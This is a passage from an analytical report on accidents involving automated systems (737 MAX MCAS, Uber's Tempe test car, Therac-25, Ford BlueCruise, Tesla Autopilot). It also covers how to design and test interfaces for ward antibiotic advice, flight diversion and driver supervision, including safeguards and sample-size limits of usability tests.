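A single well-documented crash can show what the user saw and what the designers expected the user to do about it, although crash counts without mileage cannot show how risky a system is. Readers of accident reports often conclude that more transparency would have prevented the deaths. *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) draws a similar lesson from several famous accidents, that "bad user interfaces kill people." This lesson needs testing on each accident separately, because a clearer screen, a better manual and a second sensor are different remedies.

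### Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX 8, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees too high on the Ethiopian one. MCAS then pushed the nose down for nine or ten seconds at a time. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and could start again. On the Lion Air flight it did so more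 than 20 times in six minutes.

The pilots received no alert that MCAS was acting or that a sensor had failed. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared because the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The pilots also had to pull harder on the column. The Lion Air crew's manuals did not mention MCAS, so the crew could not have used them to connect these signs with it. The FAA had agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manuals on the grounds that it would operate only far outside normal flight.

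In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement of the stabiliser, correct it at once and, if it continued, follow an existing procedure that ends with switching off the electric trim. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing's engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. They did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots felt the nose drop without the shaking column or the conflicting messages. On this basis Boeing graded the failure as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots assessed it again in the simulator and the grade stayed the same.

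American guidance allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for its failure in a simulator.

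Three separate faults contributed to these crashes, and they called for different remedies.

| Fault | Remedy | Probable effect on the two flights |
|---|---|---|
| Missing disclosure | Describe MCAS in manuals and training | Might have saved the Lion Air flight; did not save the Ethiopian one |
| Faulty hazard grading | Test the sensor failure with all its alerts | Would probably have led to a higher grade and a second sensor |
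| Missing redundancy | Compare the two sensors | Would have kept MCAS off on both flights |

The Ethiopian crash is the best evidence on disclosure because it came after the FAA had warned pilots. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add the signs of a false sensor reading to the flight manual and told pilots to respond by switching off the electric trim and leaving it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data are consistent with the crew having used them. But the nose was still trimmed down, and at high speed the wheel for trimming by hand is very hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact the electric trim appears to have been back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

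The Ethiopian investigators' final report of 2022 blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce thrust. Better training might therefore have saved the flight. But a warning about MCAS's effects was not a dependable substitute for a second sensor. FAA analysts had estimated in December 2018 that, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly, the unmodified design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

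Disclosure might have helped more before the Lion Air crash. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew and an extra pilot in the cockpit. That captain noticed the automatic trimming, switched it off, switched it on again to check, saw the problem return and finished the flight by trimming manually. He reported the speed and altitude messages to an engineer, but according to the Indonesian investigators he did not report the shaking control column or his use of the switches, so the next crew could not learn from his report how he had contained the fault.

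Boeing had also meant every MAX to show an alert when the two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error left it working only on aircraft with an optional display. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing alert among the contributing factors. It might have been most useful to mechanics, who would have had time to trace the message to the sensor, whereas a busy crew in flight would have had one more message to deal with.

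The NTSB asked the FAA for design standards for tools that show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts appear together. It pointed to a similar problem on Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors became blocked. French investigators found that the successive failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blockage quickly. Telling pilots which action comes first is a kind of transparency, but it leaves them less to interpret. To give the right advice on the MAX, such a tool would have had to compare the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, and the same comparison could have stopped MCAS without advising the pilots at all.

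### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's 2019 final report describes how the software interpreted her.

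| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other object | Alternately still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

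Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as a newly detected object and did not identify her steady movement across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms had made test cars brake unnecessarily. The car sounded an alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel at almost the moment the car hit Herzberg.

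Uber's design relied on the operator to intervene during that second and whenever the software misjudged a hazard. But Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, rarely checked whether operators were watching the road, and switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

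After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also returned to two operators per car and began monitoring them in real time. The operator in the crash later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Transparency could most plausibly have helped through an earlier alert. If the car had sounded an alert 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 metres away, an operator who began braking hard after 1.5 seconds would have cut the speed at impact to about 25 miles an hour. An operator who needed 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time in the 129 studies mentioned earlier, would not have braked before impact. The software also still predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane, so to warn the operator at that point, the car would have had to warn about nearly every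 bicycle it passed.

Showing the changing classifications on a screen would have been even less useful, because the operator was not looking at the car's displays or the road. The same information could have been very valuable to Uber's engineers, who would have had hours to study it. A log showing that the software repeatedly lost track of one object's movement would have revealed a fault they could fix before the next drive.

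### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, at least three of whom died from their injuries. No official body published a full accident report, so the standard account is a 1993 investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, based on court papers and correspondence with regulators.

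The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator made this change within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of it. The machine then fired the strong beam without the target in place.

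The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 of the 202 units prescribed. The operator's documents did not usefully explain the code, which an internal document defined as a dose either too high or too low. The machine often stopped for minor faults, up to 40 times a day at one hospital, and staff could usually continue by pressing "P" for "proceed". The operator pressed "P" and gave the patient a second overdose. Hattab writes that frequent minor bugs had desensitised operators.

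AECL's designers had trusted the software much more than the evidence justified. On the older Therac-20, separate hardware interlocks prevented the strong beam from firing when the machine was not set up for it. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. Engineers have no good way to calculate such a probability for software, as is recognised in aviation's standards.

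Regulators eventually required AECL to make extensive changes. AECL added a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software, and a sensor that checked the position of the turntable holding the target. It also made the messages clearer, and operators could no longer press a key to continue after a serious dose fault.

A better message would probably have prevented the second overdose in Tyler, but not the first, which the patient received before any message appeared. The machine could not have displayed the true dose, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the dose detectors. An accurate message would have told the operator that the dose was unknown and that they must not continue.

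The older Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but it also had the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked. When students using the Therac-20 at the University of Chicago sometimes typed in a way that triggered the error, the hardware protection blew a fuse and no patient got an overdose. This protection did not depend on anyone noticing the error on the screen.

The last known accident, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the software then skipped a safety check. Fixing the Tyler error and rewriting its message would not have fixed this one. An independent hardware interlock could protect patients even from errors nobody had found. Hattab's principle fits the repeated dose in Tyler well, but it gives too little weight to the missing interlock.

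### Ford BlueCruise in San Antonio

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles an hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads but requires them to keep watching. The Therac-25 had at least stopped and displayed an error, but the Ford gave its driver no warning of the hazard, much like the cars in the silent-failure experiments.

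The final report, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), also covers a crash in Philadelphia eight days later, in which a Ford using BlueCruise killed two people. Neither car braked or steered away. Above 65 miles an hour, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles it has never detected moving. Ford chose this because its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden, needless braking is dangerous on a motorway. Emergency braking could still operate, but only if the camera and radar together identified the hazard with high confidence. Ford told the investigators it would not expect this in conditions like those of the two crashes.

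The San Antonio driver's display showed that hands-free driving was on. A camera tracked his eyes, and the car sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash because he was looking away from the road. In the final five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, apparently for directions to a charging station.

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
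| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. Ford's designers had in effect assumed that a driver who looks at the road has seen what is on it. The Philadelphia crash exposed a similar weakness, because the drunk driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a person recreate her position and look at the phone, the camera recorded that person as looking through the windscreen.

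For its top ratings, Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, sets a stricter test, in which the car must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, which exceeds that limit. An alert might have saved lives, depending on when it came and how he responded, but two earlier alerts had not kept his eyes on the road.

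Ford's manual instructed drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but did not disclose that above 65 miles an hour the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles. This was a failure of disclosure, because knowing about the limit would have given the driver a specific reason to keep watching on an empty road. But the investigators found that he understood what BlueCruise could do and that unfamiliarity was not a factor in either crash, so disclosing the limit in the manual would probably not have changed where he looked.

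A display of what the car had detected would have helped only if the driver had looked at it, and looking would have taken his eyes off the road, where the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A collision warning would have been more useful because it can make a sound. The system can also issue a warning with less certainty than it needs for emergency braking, since a false warning does less harm than unnecessary braking. In Philadelphia, the system requested a collision warning only 0.2 seconds before impact.

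Testing had not covered these conditions. The Mach-E did well in three safety organisations' emergency-braking tests, but the fastest test with a stopped car was at about 50 miles an hour. An American rule due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid a stopped car at up to 62 miles an hour, including at night. Above that speed, the braking must activate but need not prevent a collision. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 miles an hour would hit the stopped car at about 39 if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62. In the crash data it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76 percent in an impact at 74 miles an hour and under 1 percent at 39.

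The NTSB recommended that Ford detect repeated short glances and phones held in the driver's line of sight. It also wants BlueCruise to limit speeding more tightly and to work only when emergency braking is on. Ford does not have to follow these recommendations. Shepardson of Reuters quotes Ford as promising "serious consideration" and notes that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

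Ford also pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in the system, KTVZ reported. Even if true, this is not very reassuring, because the cruise control ignored a stopped car and the monitor accepted 0.2-second glances as Ford had designed them to. Both features could have passed a test of whether the equipment met its specification, so validation has to include the specification itself.

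### The Autopilot recall

Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot had raised concerns about driver attention years earlier. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip that ended in a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In 2018, a driver in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla crashed. The NTSB found overreliance on automation in each of its earlier investigations of such systems.

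NHTSA examined hundreds of crashes involving Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 for which it had enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before the crash. Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, while the display and sounds reminded the driver to keep a hand on the wheel. Tesla assumed that these reminders would keep drivers supervising. NHTSA concluded that they were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

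In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended drivers from using the feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not change the car's ability to detect hazards.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update, and it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency had not announced a result by the end of 2025.

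The 20 crashes are a good reason to investigate, but they do not show that the update failed. If the same cars would have had 60 such crashes without the update, it prevented 40, and if they would have had 20 anyway, it prevented none. To estimate its effect, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars drove with Autopilot on before and after the update.

### Hindsight and uneventful journeys

Investigators know how each accident ended, which makes the correct response look more obvious than it was at the time. In the MAX crashes, the pilots had to work out which of several warnings to believe before they could choose a checklist, a choice that is clear to anyone who knows that MCAS was moving the stabiliser. Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board* reports that Boeing maintained after the crashes that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow the existing procedure.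 The NTSB's chairman said that the pilots "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", and the NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

One way to guard against hindsight is to find people who faced the same problem without knowing the outcome. Three crews are known to have had this MCAS fault in service, and one recovered. If 99 in 100 crews would recover, the chance of at least two failures in three would be about 3 in 10,000. Other crews may have dealt with the fault without reporting it, in which case the true recovery rate would be higher. Even so, these three flights cast serious doubt on the assumption that nearly every crew would recover.

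In the San Antonio crash, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes and avoided the Honda, which supports the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver had time to react. The evidence from the Philadelphia crash is weaker because a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers, so the hazard was difficult even for someone who noticed it. The NTSB also cites a laboratory study in which people who saw brief clips of driving scenes missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 percent of the scenes contained one.

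Accident reports also leave out the journeys on which the same behaviour did no harm. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash. In the month-long Tesla study described earlier, drivers got a hands-on-wheel warning every 3.2 miles on average. At 70 miles an hour, that is one every two and three-quarter minutes, so if the warnings were evenly spread, nearly one in five half-minutes would contain one. The two systems monitor different things, but the comparison shows why a recent alert is weak evidence of unusual danger unless investigators know how often alerts occur without a crash following.

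American crash reports don't allow that comparison. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85 percent of the national total, while Ford reported 35. Part of that gap probably comes from uneven crash detection. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report the miles driven with such systems on. NHTSA never did, and in the 2026 report the NTSB closed the recommendation and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

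Manufacturers already have some of the missing data. On approved roads, one of Ford's programmes records every second whether BlueCruise is on and whether it is alerting the driver to look at the road. Ford could use these records to count how often drivers get two such alerts within 30 seconds and nothing happens. To study the short glances that the monitor missed, Ford would also have to record where drivers look on ordinary journeys, because the San Antonio car saved that information only from five seconds before the crash to one second after it.

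## Designing and testing an interface for one task in each setting

Ford's attention monitor did what its specification required, and it still rated a driver as attentive after he had glanced at the road for a fifth of a second. Designers therefore need to work out which errors could hurt someone, and who could realistically stop each one, before they write the specification. A workable procedure has five steps:

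1. State the harm and the time available.
2. Decide whether the machine, the user or a second safeguard must catch each error.
3. Divide the information between the moment of action, display on request, training and later review.
4. Choose safeguards that keep a mistake from becoming harm.
5. Test the result under a realistic workload, with planted failures.

The steps lead to quite different interfaces for an antibiotic recommendation on a ward, a diversion recommendation in flight, and supervision of a car's steering and speed.

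### Harm, time and the point of no return

Suppose a ward patient has a fever and a cough but is otherwise stable. A program reads his record and recommends an antibiotic and a dose. The doctor has several minutes to decide, and she can cancel the order until a nurse gives the first dose. After that, an allergic reaction could kill him within minutes. An ineffective drug would harm him more slowly, and the doctor can change it when the laboratory identifies the bacterium, often after two or three days. But if his blood pressure falls, the one-hour limit for possible septic shock applies, so the designer must also plan for an urgent version of the task.

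During a flight, the remaining fuel limits how long the crew can still switch to another airport. Suppose a passenger falls ill when the aircraft has fuel for 125 minutes, including a 30-minute final reserve that the crew must plan to keep. The airport they choose is 40 minutes away, and the nearest alternative is 25 minutes beyond it. That leaves 125 − 30 − 40 − 25 = 30 spare minutes. If the crew use these up, for example by circling, they can no longer try the first airport and still reach the second with the reserve intact. A diversion display could show the spare minutes for each airport so that the crew can see how much a poor choice would matter.

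The driver's margin is much smaller. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 58 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the average from the takeover studies, travels another 83 metres before braking. To stop before hitting a stationary car, she therefore needs a warning at least about 4.6 seconds before she would reach it at that speed.

A check is most useful just before an action becomes irreversible. On a hospital ward, that is at the bedside before the first dose, and in flight, it is while there are still minutes to spare. Drivers have no such pause, so most of their protection has to be in place before the danger appears.

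### Who can catch each error

People and devices can catch an error only if they have the right information, enough time and a reason to look. The antibiotic program can check for a recorded penicillin allergy and an out-of-date kidney test. It cannot detect an unrecorded allergy, so a nurse has to ask the patient. The doctor has examined the patient, so she is best placed to notice that he has heart failure rather than pneumonia. But clinicians in the experiments often followed wrong diagnoses, so the design also needs a review once the laboratory results are back.

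In the diversion task, software can reliably compare runway lengths and fuel. If it has no traffic data, only the crew, the airline's dispatcher or a controller can notice that an airport is about to fill up. Most of the simulator pilots who saw a recommendation overlooked that risk, so the designer should either add traffic data or have the crew ask a controller about traffic before they commit to an airport.

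The car is the hardest case. UN Regulation No. 171 (UNECE, 2024) leaves the driver responsible for driving, but she may still be looking away or have too little time to react. If the car's cruise control doesn't respond to a stopped vehicle, a separate emergency-braking system has to. If emergency braking can't do so, the manufacturer should not offer the cruise control.

### What to show, and when

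Designers can divide up information by how long it takes to absorb. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a program that suggests the order of landings and take-offs to tower controllers at Alicante, Spain. Construal level theory, from psychology, holds that people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail. McDermott and Folds had used it to define six levels of information for military displays, from a main claim that takes about ten seconds to absorb to complete data that take over an hour. After early sessions with controllers, Venditti and colleagues kept four.

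| Level | Content | When shown | Time to absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Before and during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for it | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data behind the change | During work | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

Controllers see each aircraft's place in the sequence and can point at it to see a short reason, then click for more. The designers considered several versions of the short reason and chose the simplest, which gives the time the aircraft should use the runway.

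The same structure would suit a diversion. The crew could see the reachable airports at a glance, then the factor that most favours one of them, then the fuel and weather figures, with a log for the debriefing. The psychological theory adds little, because it links nearness with detail, while a controller with an aircraft about to land wants the least detail. The reading times are more useful, but they are design targets. Venditti and colleagues had tried the design only in early sessions with rough prototypes.

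Progressive disclosure fails when users have no time to ask for more detail. A pilot has five seconds to start responding to a collision-avoidance command, which is half the time the ten-second level takes. A driver travelling at 110 kilometres an hour shouldn't be opening menus.

Showing explanations only on request has a less obvious weakness, even when the user has time to read them. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and interviewed 12 clinicians. One common pattern hides the explanation by default, and users typically open it when they disagree with the AI. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and a doctor doubts three of those 10 unaided. She opens the explanations for those three. The pattern saves her time, but it doesn't help her catch the other seven errors,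 because she agrees with the advice and leaves those explanations closed.

The program can partly address this by automatically showing the relevant detail when it finds a problem, such as a missing kidney result or a conflict with the hospital's own guideline. This doesn't help when the program doesn't detect the problem.

Sheng and colleagues also describe interfaces that withhold the AI's answer until the clinician has entered her own. Nine of the 12 clinicians thought this might help novices most, but three said that a high-risk sepsis prediction should appear at once. The antibiotic program could have the doctor enter the infection she suspects before seeing the recommendation if the patient is stable, but show the recommendation immediately if the patient has signs of shock. Trials with doctors have not shown that answering first prevents errors, but it is a reasonable option to test.

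### A ventilator display designed with clinicians

Designers can learn a lot from users before they have a working product. For *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung and colleagues (2026) designed a tablet display that would sit beside a ventilator and recommend settings, such as the volume of air per breath. In an earlier questionnaire, clinicians had narrowed 17 kinds of explanation to five.

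Two of the five appear next to the recommendation. One is a warning about unusual input values, and the other is a traffic light with a percentage for the system's certainty. A button leads to the other three, which show the inputs that were available, the inputs that mattered most, and simplified if-then rules that approximate the system's reasoning.

Four physicians and four intensive-care nurses from a German university hospital discussed mock-ups in separate groups, so that the physicians would not influence the nurses. Both groups liked the first screen. On the second, the physicians chose the most detailed list of inputs, with values and times, while the nurses chose the shortest and said they would probably not use the ranking of inputs in daily work. Jung and colleagues conclude that necessary information should not appear only on the second screen. The antibiotic program should therefore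 show on the first screen that a kidney result is missing.

All four physicians rejected the "if-then" rules as unsuitable for clinical work, although three found them easy to understand. They feared that the rules would give a false sense of security, and that less experienced colleagues would learn rules nobody had validated. If a survey had asked only whether the rules were clear, its results would have supported keeping them.

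The groups also disagreed about what to display when no input is unusual. The physicians wanted the words "No Input Warning", and the nurses wanted an empty space. The nurses' version is less cluttered, but an empty space could also mean that the check failed to run. A small symbol showing that the check ran might satisfy both groups, though designers would have to test whether people notice when it disappears.

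The study collected opinions on mock-ups with invented data, and no participant treated a real or simulated patient. All four physicians had already worked on the project, while the nurses were new to it, so familiarity may explain part of the difference between the groups. The study is good evidence about which designs to build and test next, but it cannot show whether any of them would help clinicians reject a harmful setting.

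### Safeguards that tolerate mistakes

The best safeguards are built into the design, so they work even if nobody reads the instructions. FDA guidance on human factors (how people use devices) gives the example of a dialysis machine with identical connectors for fresh and used fluid. If the maker gives each fluid a different connector, users cannot swap the two. Manuals and training rank lower because users gradually forget what they learned and may not have the manual at hand.

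Software can have interlocks too, but designers should consider what happens when each one blocks the right action. The antibiotic program could refuse to calculate a dose without a recent weight and kidney result, but this could delay treatment for a patient in shock who has had no blood test. For many antibiotics, the first dose doesn't depend on kidney function, so the program could allow a standard first dose and require the kidney result before the second.

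A limit on the machine's authority works in a similar way. The antibiotic program can recommend a drug but not order it, and the diversion program cannot change the aircraft's route. For the car, the most useful limit may be on speed. Suppose tests show that emergency braking reliably recognises a stopped car from 50 metres away and brakes half a second later. The highest speed v from which the car can stop in time satisfies

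0.5·v + v²/(2a) = 50

where a is the rate at which the car can slow down. On a dry road, with a at 8 metres per second squared, v is about 88 kilometres an hour. On a wet road, with a at 5, it is 72. At 110 on a dry road, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 70. A manufacturer that allows hands-free driving at 110 with these brakes relies on the driver to prevent that crash. Lowering the limit would make the feature less attractive on motorways, but it would also give the manufacturer a reason to improve the sensors.

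Regulators are considering giving these systems more authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that draft amendments would allow cars not to ask drivers to hold the wheel in some phases of driving. The amendments would also strengthen driver monitoring and require physical tests. A UN working party sent the draft for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but warned that the hands-off provisions might bring these systems too close to automated driving. His concern is reasonable, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel has less to do and is further from the controls.

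Confirmation steps are easy to add, but they work only while people read them. If one order in 100 is wrong and doctors must confirm every order, 99 of every 100 confirmations are unnecessary. Doctors will probably learn to press "Yes" automatically, as Therac-25 operators learned to press "P". If the software can identify five orders in 100 that contain half of the errors, and doctors confirm only those, one confirmation in ten is useful. The other half of the errors then need another safeguard.

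Confirmations are best suited to rare actions that are hard to undo. In another FDA example, a user permanently switches off an alarm when he meant to pause it. Requiring confirmation to switch the alarm off, but not to pause it, interrupts people only when a mistake would matter. The question should also make the user think about the danger. For example, "What happened when the patient last took penicillin?" is harder to answer automatically than "Are you sure?"

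Where an action is reversible, an "undo" button may be better than a confirmation question. The hospital's software could hold a routine antibiotic order for one minute before sending it, so that a doctor who notices she has picked the wrong patient can cancel it. This interrupts nobody and helps with slips, but it doesn't help with a mistaken diagnosis, because a doctor who believes her choice is right won't press "undo".

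A system also needs a safe state for when it can no longer do its job. The antibiotic program can withdraw its recommendation and link to the hospital's guideline, but it has to do so promptly because waiting for an answer may delay treatment. The diversion program can remove its ranking and keep the list of airports. A car can slow down and stop, but the San Antonio crash involved a car stopped in a motorway lane, so the system should start slowing early and leave the lane if that is safe.

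An independent monitor can catch errors that the main system cannot detect. If 2 percent of antibiotic recommendations are wrong and a second program catches 80 percent of those errors, only 0.4 percent of recommendations are wrong and go undetected. But if half of the errors come from mistakes in patients' records, and both programs read those records, the second program misses that entire half. Even if it still catches 80 percent of the other errors, the undetected share rises to 1.2 percent, three times as high. A nurse who asks the patient about allergies uses a different source of information, so she may be a better monitor than another program.

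### What a test with 15 users can prove

The current edition of the FDA's human factors guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), appeared in August. The 2016 edition set a general minimum of 15 participants from each distinct user group for the final test of a device's interface. Doctors who prescribe an antibiotic and nurses who give it would probably count as two groups, because their tasks differ.

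That minimum still seems to apply. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, reports that the FDA lists three changes from the 2016 edition, which concern definitions, documentation and the removal of a report outline. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's core expectations as unchanged.

The number 15 comes from research on finding usability problems. In a 2003 study, Faulkner had 60 people use the same software, then drew samples of different sizes from their results. Samples of 15 revealed an average of 97 percent of the known problems and never less than 90 percent. Samples of five revealed an average of about 86 percent, but one sample of five revealed only 55 percent. The FDA cautions that the chance of finding a problem varies with the users, the device and the problem itself, so no formula can give the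 right sample size for every product.

It also says the test is not meant to measure how often people make a particular error. If all 15 users complete a task without a critical error, the earlier formula for failure-free tests gives an upper limit of about 18 percent on the true error rate at 95 percent confidence, so an interface that misleads more than one user in six could still pass.

| True error rate | Chance that 15 users reveal it | 60 users | 300 users |
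|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 54% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 95% |

Small tests are still valuable because they can show why people err. In a hypothetical case in the guidance, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Interviews show that the screen confused them and two others who made no mistake, whose confusion would not appear in a count of errors. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again.

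The FDA also sets conditions that make the test more realistic. The maker's employees should not take part, except in rare cases, and participants should not think aloud. Participants should get only the training that real users would get, followed by a break before the test, since people forget some of what they learn. The test should include distractions, poor lighting or several alarms if users would face them at work. If participants make serious errors and the maker proposes a better manual or more training, it has to provide data showing that the change works.

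Some devices also need testing in actual use. A home dialysis machine that works well in a conference room may work badly in a crowded bedroom. Clinical studies include more people, but the FDA warns that participants usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. So the error rate in such a study may be lower than in ordinary use.

### Planting failures

Designers have to include wrong recommendations in the test to find out how many of them users accept. For the antibiotic program, 50 doctors could each treat 40 simulated patients in two hours, with a pager interrupting them. Two of the 40 recommendations would be wrong, one because of an old kidney test result and one because of a wrong diagnosis. That error rate is much closer to real use than the one in the trials where half of the recommendations were wrong.

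The test would produce 100 responses to wrong advice. If doctors rejected 70, the 95 percent interval for the rejection rate would run from about 60 to 78 percent, or somewhat wider if some doctors are much more careful than others. Showing ten errors to each of ten doctors would also produce 100 responses, but those doctors would soon become suspicious. Another group of doctors should treat the same patients without the program, so that the designers can estimate how many mistakes the advice caused. The designers should also measure how often doctors reject correct advice and how long urgent patients wait for their first dose.

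Before any doctor relies on the program, it could run on the ward with its output hidden, as the TCAS prototype did on scheduled flights. This would measure how often the program is wrong about that hospital's patients, but not how doctors respond to it.

The diversion program needs a test with two-pilot crews, because the second pilot is one of the safeguards. The diversion should come as a surprise in a session that seems to be about something else. The planted error could be an airport that looks ideal on the list but has no space for more aircraft. Even if all of fifteen crews caught the error in time, the upper bound on the rate of missing it would be 18 percent, so the makers should not claim that crews will reliably catch it.

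Measuring rare lapses by drivers would take well over a thousand people, as the earlier calculation for a silent failure showed. It is more practical to test the emergency braking directly, by driving at a dummy car on a track at every permitted speed, in the dark and in the rain. Engineers can also feed recorded eye movements into the attention monitor. Testing the monitor with the San Antonio driver's three short glances at the road would have exposed the flaw in Ford's counting rule without putting anyone at risk.

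### The three designs

In the table, "evidence" means at least one experiment, service record or investigation supports the choice, even if only modestly. "Rule" means a regulation requires it for this kind of system. "Judgement" means the choice follows from the reasoning above but still needs testing.

| Design choice | Antibiotic on a ward | Diversion in flight | Supervision of a car |
|---|---|---|---|
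| Shown at the moment of action | Evidence: a simple screen. Judgement: drug, dose and any missing or unusual input | Evidence: a list of airports with key figures, available throughout the flight | Rule: a prompt to look at the road, with sound or vibration |
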